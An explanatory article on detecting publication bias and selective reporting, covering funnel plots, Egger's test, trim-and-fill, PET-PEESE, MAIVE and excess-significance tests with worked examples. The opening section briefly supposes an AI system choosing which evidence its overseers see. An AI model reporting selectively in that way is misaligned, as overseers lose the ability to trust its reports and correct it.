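# Detecting publication bias and selective reporting from the pattern of reported results

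## Why do missing results leave a statistical trace?

Publication bias exists when a result's chance of publication depends on what the result shows. Typically, a study that finds a clear effect is published, while an equally careful study that finds nothing goes unpublished. Selective reporting is a wider term for any process in which researchers' findings determine what they report, including which outcomes they mention in a published paper. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that more than 97% of roughly 300 psychology articles reported significant results. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* recounts this figure along with similar findings from economics, sociology and medicine.

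Readers of a selectively reported literature cannot see the missing results. But if the selection followed a rule, such as a preference for significant results, that rule also shaped the results that remain. Since the late 1970s, statisticians have tried to infer the selection from those results. The same problem arises wherever one party picks the evidence another uses to judge, whether the first is a drug company, a research team or an AI system reporting to its overseers.

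### Effects, errors and significance

Van Aert and Niemeyer (2022), in *Publication Bias*, reanalyse seven trials of cognitive-behaviour therapy for problem gambling. Each trial compared the recent financial losses of treated patients with those of a control group. An effect size puts such a difference on a scale that can be compared across studies. Here it is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). In one trial, the average loss was 0.587 standard deviations lower among treated patients than among controls.

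A different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For two groups of *n* people each, it is roughly √(2/*n*), so a study needs four times as many people to halve it. The trial's standard error was 0.276. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-statistic, here 2.13. The p-value is the probability of a z-statistic at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the treatment had no effect. For 2.13 it is .033. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, which corresponds to a z-statistic beyond 1.96 in either direction. Results at 1.95 and 1.97 provide almost the same evidence, but authors and editors often treat them very differently, and much of what follows depends on this difference in treatment.

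When the true effect is zero, 5% of studies still cross the significance threshold by chance (Type I errors). When there is a real effect, the probability of a significant result is the study's power, which depends on the effect size and the study size. A study has 50% power if the true effect is 1.96 times its standard error, because its estimate is then as likely to land above the threshold as below it. At 2.8 standard errors, the power is 80%.

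Meta-analysis combines the studies on a question into one estimate. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the studies measure the same true effect, and weights each by one over its squared standard error. In the gambling trials, the most precise trial has an effect of only 0.291 and receives about a third of the total weight, while the trial with the largest effect, 0.989, receives about 6%. The combined estimate is 0.519. A random-effects meta-analysis allows each study its own true effect, and estimates the average of these effects and how much they vary. This variation, beyond what chance error would produce, is called heterogeneity. Van Aert and Niemeyer estimated no heterogeneity in the gambling trials, though seven studies can hardly rule it out, and considerable heterogeneity in 24 trials of collaborative care for depression and anxiety. The choice of model matters for selective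 reporting because random-effects weights are more even, so small studies have more influence on the combined estimate.

### How results go missing

Researchers may leave a whole study unpublished, or publish it but drop some of the outcomes they measured. They may also p-hack, which means trying several analyses or outcomes and reporting the one that gives the result they want.

Missing studies are hard to count because usually nobody has a list of all the studies that researchers conducted. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used a case where such a list exists. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers accept fewer than a quarter of proposals, and the programme requires adequate statistical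 power, so poor design is unlikely to explain why a study is missing. Franco and colleagues took all 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They could classify 221 of the studies. They counted results as strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

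| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published in a journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

A null result was about a third as likely as a strong one to reach a journal. Most of the loss happened before submission. Among studies that were written up, strength of results was not significantly related to publication. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no prospect of publication and nine had turned to other work. The other two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples in place of the TESS data. The classification of results relies on the researchers' own accounts, but Franco and colleagues report that even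 implausibly high rates of misclassification would not overturn the finding. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined later TESS projects and again found researchers leaving insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

Omissions inside published papers are also common. In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) studied experiments whose funder required the questionnaires and data to be public. About 70% of the studies did not report every outcome, and about 40% did not fully report every experimental condition. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones. P-hacking can do more damage, because it creates positive findings. A researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes of an ineffective treatment has a 23%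 chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵), and a reader who sees only that outcome will think the chance was 5%.

Missing results can leave a statistical trace only if their absence depends on what they show. If they are missing for unrelated reasons, such as a trial that never started, the average becomes less precise but is not biased. *Beyond Publication Bias*, a set of conference slides by Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), traced hypotheses that economists had registered in advance for randomised trials. Eight to nine years later, 58% had no available result, yet 64% of the available results were null. When the team pressed authors for the missing findings, those they recovered showed the same mix of null and significant results as those already public. The recovered findings made up only a small part of the gap, so the rest may differ.

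### What selection does to the results that remain

Suppose researchers run 100 studies of a treatment whose true effect is 0.30, each with 85 people per group and therefore 50% power. On average, 50 of the studies give significant results. If the researchers withhold half of the nonsignificant results, readers see 50 significant results and 25 nonsignificant ones. About 67% of the reported results are then significant, compared with 50% of all the results.

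The average effect also rises when nonsignificant results are missing. In studies of this size, an estimate has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant, so the significant estimates average 0.42 and the nonsignificant ones 0.18. All 100 estimates average 0.30, which is the true effect, but the 75 that readers see average 0.34.

How far the average moves depends on the size of the studies. In the table below, the true effect is always 0.30 and the same selection is applied to smaller and larger studies. The last column shows the harsher case, in which researchers withhold every nonsignificant result.

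| People per group | Standard error | Power | Average reported effect, half of nonsignificant results withheld | Average reported effect, all of them withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 19% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 85 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 85% | 0.31 | 0.33 |

If a treatment's true effect is about 0.3 standard deviations and a trial has 25 people per group, an estimate must reach 0.55 to be significant. Every significant result in favour of the treatment therefore overstates the effect by at least 80%. With 200 per group the threshold falls to about 0.20. Most estimates exceed that, so selecting for significance removes few of them. Real trials show shifts of a similar order. Driessen and colleagues (2015), as summarised by van Aert and Niemeyer, found that 13 of 55 grant-funded trials of psychological treatments for depression had gone unpublished, and that adding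 them to the meta-analysis lowered the estimated effect by 0.13 standard deviations.

The example contains the three traces that analysts look for. One is a link between effect size and study size. Without selection, small and large studies of the same effect scatter around the same value, but in the table the small studies report larger effects. A funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision, makes this pattern visible. Selection is only one possible cause, since small trials may also treat sicker patients or deliver a treatment more intensively.

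Another trace is a surplus of significant results. Van Aert and Niemeyer cite a survey in which 90% of sampled psychology papers supported their main hypothesis, far more than we would expect given the low average power of psychological studies. But power usually has to be estimated from the reported results, which selection has already inflated. In the 100-study example, the average reported z-statistic is 2.2, which would suggest power of about 60%. Comparing the observed 67% significance rate with 60% instead of the correct 50% would hide most of the excess.

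Selection can also show up in the distribution of the z-statistics. Before selection, about eight of the 100 studies would have z-statistics between 1.76 and 1.96, and about eight between 1.96 and 2.16. After selection, about four remain in the lower range and eight in the upper. Nothing about the effects being studied would halve the frequency of results at exactly 1.96, so a drop there points to decisions by researchers or journals. P-hacking can instead pile up results just past the threshold, where an analyst who has been trying alternatives can stop. Four against eight could easily be chance, however, and it takes far more results to show a jump convincingly.

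### Rosenthal's fail-safe N

The first widely used calculation for missing studies relied on none of these traces. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, published in 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described an extreme possibility, that journals contain the 5% of studies that are Type I errors while the file drawers hold the 95% that found nothing. He proposed to measure how much hidden material a conclusion could tolerate. Adding up the z-statistics of *k* published studies and dividing by √*k* gives a combined z-statistic. Hidden studies that average zero leave the sum unchanged and increase the divisor, so one can solve for the number *X* that would pull the combined result down to the one-sided .05 threshold of 1.645:

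*X* = (sum of the z-statistics)² / 2.706 − *k*

The fail-safe N is the number of unreported studies averaging no effect that would make a combined result nonsignificant, and a large value was supposed to be reassuring. In 1978, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin calculated a fail-safe N of 65,122 for 345 studies of interpersonal expectations and concluded that file drawers could hardly contain that many.

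Rosenthal's fail-safe N is misleading because it assumes that hidden studies average zero, which cannot be true if researchers have published the most significant ones. Schonemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, reproduce a counterexample that Richard Darlington devised in 1980. In his example, every effect in a field is zero, and only the 5% of studies that reach significance by chance are published. Researchers would need to run 6,900 studies to produce 345 publications, leaving 6,555 unpublished. If those 345 are all significant in the predicted direction, their z-statistics average about 2.06, and Rosenthal's formula gives a fail-safe N of roughly 187,000. A reader would conclude that the finding was secure, even though every effect is zero. The 6,555 hidden studies average about −0.11, which is enough to cancel the published results.

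Schonemann and Scargle generalise the point. If a fraction α of all studies passes the publication threshold and the rest have a probability β of publication anyway, the hidden share is (1 − α)(1 − β), whatever the distribution of the results. With α at .05 and β at .01, that gives about 16 hidden studies for each published one, compared with the 189 implied by Rosenthal and Rubin's figure. They infer that publication bias could explain any meta-analytic conclusion. This seems too strong, because Franco and colleagues measured far less suppression, with roughly one study staying out of the journals for each one that got in. P-hacking makes this less reassuring, since it raises the share of studies that pass the threshold, so fewer have to be hidden.

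The critique was slow to gain acceptance. J. D. Elashoff published a counterexample in 1978, in the same journal issue as Rosenthal and Rubin's figure of 65,122, but the method spread anyway. *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's 1979 paper, rejected Darlington's manuscript in 1981 and a similar one by Hoben Thomas in 1988. Schonemann and Scargle credit a 1988 paper by Satish Iyengar and Joel Greenhouse with finally correcting the record. Iyengar and Greenhouse also suggested modelling the selection directly, by fitting a function for the probability that a study with a given result gets published. This takes much more computation than the fail-safe N, whose simplicity was its main attraction.

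## What does an asymmetric funnel plot show?

Richard Light and David Pillemer introduced the funnel plot in their 1984 book *Summing Up*. Each point on the plot is a study. The horizontal axis gives the study's effect size, and the vertical axis usually gives its standard error, reversed so that large, precise studies sit at the top. If all the studies measure the same true effect and researchers report every one, the points form an upside-down funnel, because chance scatters the results of small studies more widely. Analysts often draw the sides of the funnel 1.96 standard errors either side of the fixed-effect average, where they should enclose about 95% of the points.

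Suppose the true effect is 0.10. Most studies with a standard error of 0.05 will give estimates between 0.00 and 0.20, and most with a standard error of 0.30 will give estimates between −0.49 and 0.69. If researchers withhold small studies with low estimates, the lower left of the funnel empties and the plot leans to the right. Withholding low estimates shifts the results of large studies less. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) also point out, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, that large trials rarely go unreported, while small ones easily can. The plot needs studies of different sizes, because studies with the same standard error lie on a horizontal line and don't form a funnel.

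In 2005, Norma Terrin and colleagues found that researchers had only a limited ability to tell by eye which funnel plots came from selectively published studies. This difficulty is one reason statisticians have looked for a numerical test.

### Egger's regression

The standard test comes from Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*. It fits a straight line to the studies' z-statistics, using the inverse of the standard error (the precision) as the predictor:

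z = *a* + *b* × (1 / standard error)

When all studies share one true effect and no results are missing, each z-statistic should equal that effect times the study's precision, apart from chance error. The line then passes through the origin, and its slope *b* is the effect. If small studies report larger effects, their z-statistics are too high for their precision and the line misses the origin. The test is whether the intercept *a* differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

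Multiplying the equation by the standard error gives an equivalent form that most later work uses:

effect = *b* + *a* × standard error, with each study weighted by 1 / standard error²

Now *a* is the slope and *b* is the intercept, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that it has no chance error. Suppose, for example, that six studies have effects of exactly 0.10 + 1.5 × standard error.

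| Standard error | Effect | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 3.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 2.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.325 | 2.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.550 | 1.83 |

The fixed-effect average of these studies is 0.22. Egger's regression gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.10. If we treat the studies' standard errors as correct, *a* has a standard error of about 0.71, so the asymmetry is significant (p = .035). A general test for heterogeneity gives p = .49 on the same studies. Egger and colleagues expected their test to be more sensitive than a general one because it looks for one specific pattern.

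*Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), a meta-analysis of company boards and their environmental, social and governance scores, follows a convention in economics that counts selection as "little to modest" if the slope is below 1 or not significant. The slope for the six studies exceeds that limit. However, the slope does not show how many results are missing. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) criticizes regression methods in general for this, because their coefficients do not translate into an intuitive measure such as the proportion of nonsignificant results that went unreported.

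To test whether asymmetry predicted misleading conclusions, Egger and colleagues compared meta-analyses with later single large trials that were at least as precise. They found only eight such pairs. In four, the meta-analysis and the trial agreed, meaning their estimates pointed the same way and lay within 30% of each other. In the other four, the meta-analysis had shown a larger benefit than the trial. Three of those four meta-analyses had asymmetric funnel plots, and none of the four that agreed did. The remaining misleading meta-analysis, on aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia, had only six trials, and its plot became asymmetric once the team added nine later ones.

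Egger and colleagues also tested 75 other meta-analyses. They found asymmetry in 14 of 37 (38%) from leading medical journals and in 5 of 38 (13%) from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They counted any p-value below .1 as asymmetry, so chance alone should produce a rate of about 10%, close to the rate for Cochrane. They also ran each regression with and without weights and kept whichever intercept was further from zero, which raises the false-positive rate much as p-hacking does. This procedure is less likely to explain the gap between Cochrane and the journals, because it was the same for both.

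An older test, published by Colin Begg and Madhuchhanda Mazumdar in 1994, uses ranks to check whether studies with larger variances (squared standard errors) also tend to have larger standardised effects. Egger and colleagues applied it to their eight meta-analyses and got a significant result for only one. In *Addressing reporting biases*, Cochrane's 2017 guidance, Sterne, Egger and colleagues advise against Begg's test because it has the same statistical problems as Egger's and less power.

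### Correcting the average

If the lean in a funnel plot comes from missing results, the plot might also tell us what the average would have been without the selection. Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie's trim-and-fill method, published in 2000, tries to put the missing studies back. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the average effect, and rank all the studies by their distance from it, ignoring direction.
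2. Estimate the number of missing studies from the ranks on the heavier side. One common formula is (4*T* − *n*(*n* + 1)) / (2*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of studies and *T* is the sum of the ranks on that side.
3. Remove that many of the most extreme studies from the heavier side, recalculate the average and estimate the missing number again. Repeat until the number stops changing.
4. Restore the removed studies, add a mirror image of each on the opposite side, and average everything.

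In the six-study example, five studies lie above the average and their ranks add up to 19, which gives an estimate of 34/11, or about three, missing studies. Removing the three largest effects lowers the average from 0.22 to 0.20. The estimate of three does not change, so the method adds three invented studies with effects of 0.00, −0.07 and −0.15. The corrected average is 0.20, barely below the original 0.22. Trim-and-fill can make little or no correction even when the trend is strong, because it ranks studies by distance from the average and ignores how that distance relates to their precision. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, smaller experiments reported larger effects for one of the two outcomes and Egger's test was highly significant (p < .001), yet trim-and-fill added no studies.

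Regression offers a more direct correction. The precision-effect test (PET) takes the intercept of Egger's weighted regression as the corrected effect. The precision-effect estimate with standard errors (PEESE) replaces the standard error with its square:

PET: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error

PEESE: effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error²

Both weight each study by 1 / standard error². There are two equations because selection distorts the funnel differently depending on the true effect. If the true effect is zero and researchers publish only significant results in the favoured direction, the average reported effect is about 2.3 standard errors at every study size. Plotted against standard error, this is a straight line through zero, which PET fits well. If the true effect is positive, selection barely affects large studies, and the overstatement grows faster and faster as studies get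 smaller, as in the earlier table for a true effect of 0.30. A curve fits this pattern better than a line, and PET would underestimate the effect.

Analysts don't know in advance whether the true effect is zero, so they use PET to decide which estimate to report. If the PET intercept is not significantly above zero, they report PET. If it is, they report PEESE. In the six-study example, the PET intercept is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07. This is not significantly above zero (one-sided p = .08), so they would report 0.10. If each study were duplicated, both regressions would give the same estimates, but the PET intercept would become significant (p = .02) and analysts would report the PEESE estimate of 0.17. The corrected effect would rise by 70% although the added studies contained no new effect sizes. Psychologists have argued over corrections of this type in research on self-control,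 where PET-PEESE pointed to an effect near zero.

A simpler approach, the weighted average of adequately powered estimates, discards studies with less than 80% power because they are the most likely to mislead. To calculate power, analysts treat the fixed-effect average of all the studies as the true effect, and keep any study whose standard error is below that average divided by 2.8. In the example the limit is 0.22 / 2.8 = 0.08, so only the most precise study qualifies and the estimate is 0.175. But selection has inflated the average used to set the limit. If the true effect were 0.10, the limit would be 0.036 and none of the six studies would qualify. In many fields no study qualifies even with the inflated limit, and analysts then use the average of all the studies.

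| Method | Estimate from the six studies |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.36 |
| Fixed-effect average | 0.22 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.20 |
| Adequately powered studies only | 0.175 |
| PEESE | 0.17 |
| PET | 0.10 |

The corrected estimates differ by a factor of two. Simulations can show which method does best under a given kind of selection, but a meta-analyst rarely knows what kind of selection occurred, or whether any did.

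### The same plot with nothing missing

The six studies could have arisen in at least two ways. In one, the true effect is 0.10 in every study and selection accounts for the rest of each estimate. Each of the six estimates lies exactly 1.5 standard errors above 0.10, and an estimate reported without selection lands that high or higher about 7% of the time. Researchers would have had to run about 90 studies to get six like these, and withhold the other 84. P-hacking could have produced the same six results with fewer hidden studies, or none.

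In the other, researchers reported every study they ran, and the small studies had larger true effects. Perhaps the smallest trial treated severely ill patients at a specialist clinic, where the treatment's true effect was 0.55, while the largest enrolled mild cases from general practice, where it was 0.175. The funnel plot, Egger's regression and all the corrected estimates would be identical, because they use only the effects and standard errors. But the corrections would now be wrong. PET's 0.10 would be lower than the true effect in all six trials, and the smallest trial's uncorrected result would be a better guide than the corrected estimates for a doctor with severely ill patients.

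An asymmetric funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. Egger and colleagues found asymmetry in a meta-analysis of hospital consultations for elderly patients. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), who had conducted that meta-analysis, replied that the asymmetry was probably due to true heterogeneity. The journal printed their letter under the same title as Egger's paper, *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*. Egger and colleagues had already conceded that the larger trials may have delivered the service less thoroughly. Small trials can also be less rigorous, which inflates their results even if every result is published.

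The trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack are a well-known example of how hard it is to tell the causes of asymmetry apart. A meta-analysis of small trials found that magnesium reduced deaths, but the ISIS-4 trial, with 58,050 patients, then found no benefit. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues show that the funnel plot of all the trials is clearly asymmetric, and that the combined result depends on the model. A fixed-effect analysis gives ISIS-4 90% of the weight and finds no benefit, while in a random-effects analysis the small trials dominate and magnesium appears to reduce deaths.

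Sterne, Sutton and colleagues do not think publication bias fully explains the magnesium results. They use a contour-enhanced funnel plot, which adds lines showing where results become significant. Selection for significance should leave a gap in the nonsignificant region, so if studies seem to be missing where they would have been significant, the asymmetry probably has another cause. Many of the small magnesium trials were published even though the benefits they reported were not significant. Poor methods in the small trials could explain the benefit, as could the later spread of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, which may have left magnesium with less to add. Egger and colleagues considered the explanation based on these drugs in 1997 and thought the trial data did not support it.

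When one study reports many estimates, analysts can check for this kind of confounding by comparing estimates within that study. If the less precise estimates are also the larger ones, differences between studies cannot be the reason. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (2026), which has more than a thousand estimates of one economic quantity, includes a regression that makes this comparison. Clinical trials seldom report many estimates for a single outcome, so the check is rarely available for them.

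### Asymmetry from arithmetic and from chance

Some effect measures produce asymmetry by themselves. Medical trials often count events such as deaths and report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the event in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. Analysts use its logarithm, whose standard error depends on the number of events. Suppose two trials each have 100 people per group and 20 deaths among the controls. If 10 treated patients die in the first trial, its log odds ratio is −0.81, with a standard error of 0.42. If 5 die in the second, its log odds ratio is −1.56, with a standard error of 0.52. The trials are the same size, and luck could easily account for the difference in deaths, yet the trial with the larger estimated effect has the larger standard error and sits lower in the funnel. Egger's test will therefore be significant too often when treatments have large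 effects or events are rare. Standardised mean differences have a milder form of the same problem.

Two replacement tests avoid this link. The test by Roger Harbord and colleagues compares the number of events in the treated group with the number expected if the treatment had no effect, and uses the variance of that difference to measure precision. The test by Jaime Peters and colleagues regresses the log odds ratio on the inverse of the total sample size, which does not depend on chance variation in the event counts. Both tests can still give false positives when heterogeneity is substantial.

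Chance can also cause asymmetry, particularly because most meta-analyses of trials contain few studies. A funnel can stay symmetrical even though many studies are missing, if researchers publish significant results in both directions and withhold only the inconclusive ones. A nonsignificant test for asymmetry is also weak evidence against publication bias when the test has low power.

Egger and colleagues listed most of these causes in 1997, but many readers apparently read only the paper's title, according to *The case of the misleading funnel plot*, a 2006 article by Joseph Lau, John Ioannidis and colleagues. The misreading persists in *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people learn to sort sounds, which explains that a slope significantly different from zero suggests "a statistically significant bias". Software may encourage this. *Meta-Analysis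 with JASP, Part I* (2025), a tutorial for a free statistics program, shows that the program's menu lists the asymmetry tests under "Publication Bias / Sensitivity Analyses". They are more accurately called tests for small-study effects, the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects, whatever the reason.

### Cochrane's guidance

Sterne, Egger and colleagues' 2017 chapter for the Cochrane Handbook tells reviewers to use asymmetry tests only when a meta-analysis has at least 10 studies, and warns that the minimum may be substantially higher in some situations. With fewer studies, the tests have too little power to distinguish real asymmetry from chance. The chapter also advises against testing when the studies are all of similar size. It recommends Egger's test for differences between means. For odds ratios, it recommends the Harbord or Peters test when heterogeneity is low, and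 a test by Gerta Rücker and colleagues that transforms the event rates when heterogeneity is high. Reviewers should choose one test in advance, since running several and reporting the most extreme would distort the p-value. Only a minority of Cochrane's own meta-analyses meet these criteria, and the six-study example does not.

Later editions have moved towards looking for the missing evidence directly. According to Cochrane's record of changes, the 2024 edition introduced ROB-ME (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence) without changing the required standards for conducting reviews. This tool gives reviewers a structured way to judge whether whole studies or particular results are missing because of what they found. Reviewers can use a funnel plot as evidence, as well as a trial registry that lists a completed study with no published results.

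### When the standard errors are selected too

All the methods so far assume that a study's standard error is fixed. This is reasonable for a randomised trial, where the standard error depends mainly on the number of participants. In observational research, where researchers analyse data they did not generate by experiment, the standard error also depends on choices made during the analysis. For example, a study of how teachers affect test scores has to allow for similarities between pupils in the same class. Researchers could do this by grouping pupils by class, teacher, school or year, and each grouping gives a different standard error. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, examine what happens when researchers make these choices to get statistically significant results.

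A researcher whose result is just short of significance can reach it by inflating the estimate or shrinking the standard error. Inflating the estimate moves the study sideways in the funnel plot, and the standard corrections help because imprecise studies need the most inflation. Shrinking the standard error moves the study upwards, where those corrections give studies the most weight. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and two studies of equal size find effects of +0.20 and −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.20. Their average is zero. If the researchers behind the positive result find an analysis that halves its standard error, the result becomes significant (z = 2.0) and its weight quadruples. The fixed-effect average rises to 0.12, although neither estimate has changed and the unweighted average is still zero.

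Irsova and colleagues call this spurious precision. They simulated researchers who can replace an important control variable with a less relevant one if doing so makes a result significant, which changes both the estimate and its standard error. They compared seven methods, including the fixed-effect average, PET-PEESE, the adequately powered average and two selection models. As selection on standard errors became more important, the correction methods became more biased, until the plain unweighted mean did better. This could happen even when selection on standard errors was only about a third as common as selection on estimates.

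Their remedy, the meta-analysis instrumental variable estimator (MAIVE), relies on sample size, which is harder to manipulate than a standard error. It first fits a line predicting each study's squared standard error from its sample size *N*:

standard error² = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × (1 / *N*)

It then runs PET-PEESE without weights, using the predicted values in place of the reported ones. In the two-study example, both studies have the same number of participants, so they get the same predicted precision. This removes the advantage the positive study gained by halving its standard error.

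Irsova and colleagues applied MAIVE to several hundred existing meta-analyses, mostly in economics. Sample size strongly predicted the reported standard errors in 239 of them, and in 169 of these (71%) the MAIVE estimate was closer to zero than the PET-PEESE estimate. We would expect this if spurious precision were inflating published averages, but an estimate closer to zero is not necessarily more accurate. The simulations are better evidence on accuracy because the true effect is known, though they depend on assumptions about how researchers p-hack.

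MAIVE is imprecise in small meta-analyses and works poorly when sample size does not predict the reported standard errors well. It also fails if researchers choose their sample sizes according to the effects they expect. Researchers who recruit more people because they expect a small effect create a link between effect size and study size that the adjustment does not remove, and the funnel plot will be asymmetric even if every result is reported.

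## Are there more significant results than the studies could have produced?

Funnel plot methods need studies of different sizes, and a funnel can be asymmetric even when no results are missing. Another group of tests counts the significant results instead of looking at how effect size varies with study size. Ten studies with 35% power should produce about 3.5 significant results. If nine of the ten are significant, either the researchers were extremely lucky or the reported results are not a fair sample of what they found.

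John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos turned this comparison into the test of excess significance in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings* (2007). In its most common form, it works as follows:

1. Combine the reported results into an average effect.
2. Treat that average as the true effect in every study, and use each study's standard error to calculate its power.
3. Add up the powers to get the expected number of significant results, *E*.
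4. Count the significant results actually reported, *O*, and calculate how often chance would produce at least that many.

With ten studies at 35% power, the probability of exactly nine significant results is 10 × 0.35⁹ × 0.65, or 0.00051, and the probability of ten is 0.35¹⁰, or 0.00003. Nine or more would therefore occur by chance in about one set in 1,850. For larger sets of *M* studies, analysts can use an approximation:

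χ² = (*O* − *E*)² / *E* + (*O* − *E*)² / (*M* − *E*)

Here it gives 13.3, far beyond the 2.71 that corresponds to p = .10, the usual cutoff for this test.

The test cannot show what caused a surplus of significant results. In *Significance-chasing bias*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos grouped unpublished studies, selective analysis and fabricated data under one name, and their test covers all three. In *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (2013), the psychologist Gregory Francis simulated researchers who add participants one at a time and stop as soon as the result is significant. For most effect sizes, nearly 40% of sets of five such experiments failed the test, although the researchers had hidden no experiments.

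### Power estimated from inflated results

The calculation above used the true power, but analysts have to estimate power from reported effects that selection has already inflated.

Suppose researchers ran 26 equally large studies with 35% power, and nine were significant. They reported those nine and only one of the other 17. The true effect is 1.58 standard errors, but the ten reported effects would typically average about 2.47 standard errors. A study with a true effect that large has 70% power, so the expected number of significant results among the ten is seven instead of 3.5. Nine or more would then occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the test would not flag the set.

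In Francis's simulations, the test's ability to detect missing results depended heavily on which effect size he used to calculate power. He generated sets of ten experiments with about 50% power and discarded every nonsignificant result. When he calculated power from the true effect, 84% of these sets failed the test, but only 8.5% failed when he used the average of the reported effects. False alarms were rare with the average reported effect, as only 0.5% of fully reported sets failed.

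Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, proposed two alternatives that do not use the average effect. In his incredibility test, the analyst calculates each study's observed power, which is the power it would have if its own estimate were the true effect. A result exactly at the significance threshold has 50% observed power, and the gambling trial with a z-statistic of 2.13 has 57%. The analyst then compares the average observed power with the share of significant results. Selection inflates observed power too, so a surplus of significant results that remains is strong evidence of bias.

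Schimmack's replication index is meant to remove the inflation by subtracting the surplus from the average observed power, which gives 2 × average observed power − share of significant results. If average observed power is 75% and every result is significant, the index is 50%. The table below shows the results of each method for the ten reported studies.

| How power is estimated | Estimated power | Expected significant results | Chance of nine or more |
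|---|---|---|---|
| True power | 35% | 3.5 | 0.05% |
| Average reported effect | 70% | 7.0 | 14% |
| Average observed power | 67% | 6.7 | 11% |
| Replication index | 44% | 4.4 | 0.4% |

The replication index comes closest to the true power here, but it can cause false alarms when power is high, because observed power tends to underestimate true power above 50%. In a fully reported set of 100 studies with 85% power, average observed power would be about 77% and the index about 69%, so the 85 significant results would look like a large surplus. Schimmack's *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* acknowledges that the index may have a higher false-positive rate than the incredibility test.

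The original test has a different problem when true effects vary between studies. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and report them all. Half test treatments that do nothing, and half test treatments with true effects of three standard errors. We would expect about 45 significant results. But the test uses the average effect of 1.5 standard errors, which gives 32% power and an expected count of 32, so it finds a surplus even though no results are missing.

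*Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance* (Stanley, Doucouliagos and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the proportion of statistical significance test, which calculates the expected share of significant results from each study's standard error and estimates of the average true effect and its variance. In the example, this raises the expected number of significant results to about 43, and the surplus almost disappears, but selection still inflates the estimated average effect. In *Power Failure* (2026), a post on his blog Replication Index, Schimmack argues that the way the new test guards against false alarms makes it miss too much real selection.

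### Testing a single paper

In 2012 Francis applied the test to individual psychology papers in a series of critiques. One paper, by Sascha Topolinski and Peggy Sparenberg, concluded that clockwise movement makes people more open to novelty. In one of its experiments, people who took jellybeans from a tray that turned clockwise chose more unconventional flavours than people whose tray turned the other way. All four experiments supported the theory, but Francis estimated that their chances of supporting it were 57%, 53%, 51% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.078 that all four would succeed, which is below the test's cutoff of 0.1. He then simulated 10,000 fully reported sets of experiments with the same sample sizes and effects, and only 17 failed the test.

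Francis concluded that readers should not count such a set as evidence for its theory, though the theory might still be true. He compared withholding experiments to dropping inconvenient participants, a practice for which journals retract papers. In response to his critiques, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning disclosed an unreported sixth experiment that narrowly missed significance, and Jeff Galak and Tom Meyvis disclosed five more experiments with smaller effects, some of them nonsignificant. Galak and Meyvis maintained that their effect was still convincing when they combined all the experiments.

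Uri Simonsohn of the Wharton School objected that Francis was himself reporting selectively. In *It Does Not Follow*, published in 2012, he called the critiques "ironically biased by cherry picking". If Francis tested many papers and wrote up only those that failed, some of the failures would be due to chance. Francis replied, correctly, that his choice of papers did not change the false-positive rate for any one of them. But the share of published critiques that are false alarms depends on how common selective reporting is. At the rates in Francis's simulation, about one failure in 18 would be a false alarm if half of all papers were selectively reported.

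Francis later tested articles from *Science* and *Psychological Science* more systematically. He reported that 83% of the articles he analysed from *Science* and 82% of those from *Psychological Science* failed the test, in a comment on a blog post that sides with his critics (Etz, 2014, *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*). These surveys are a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking.

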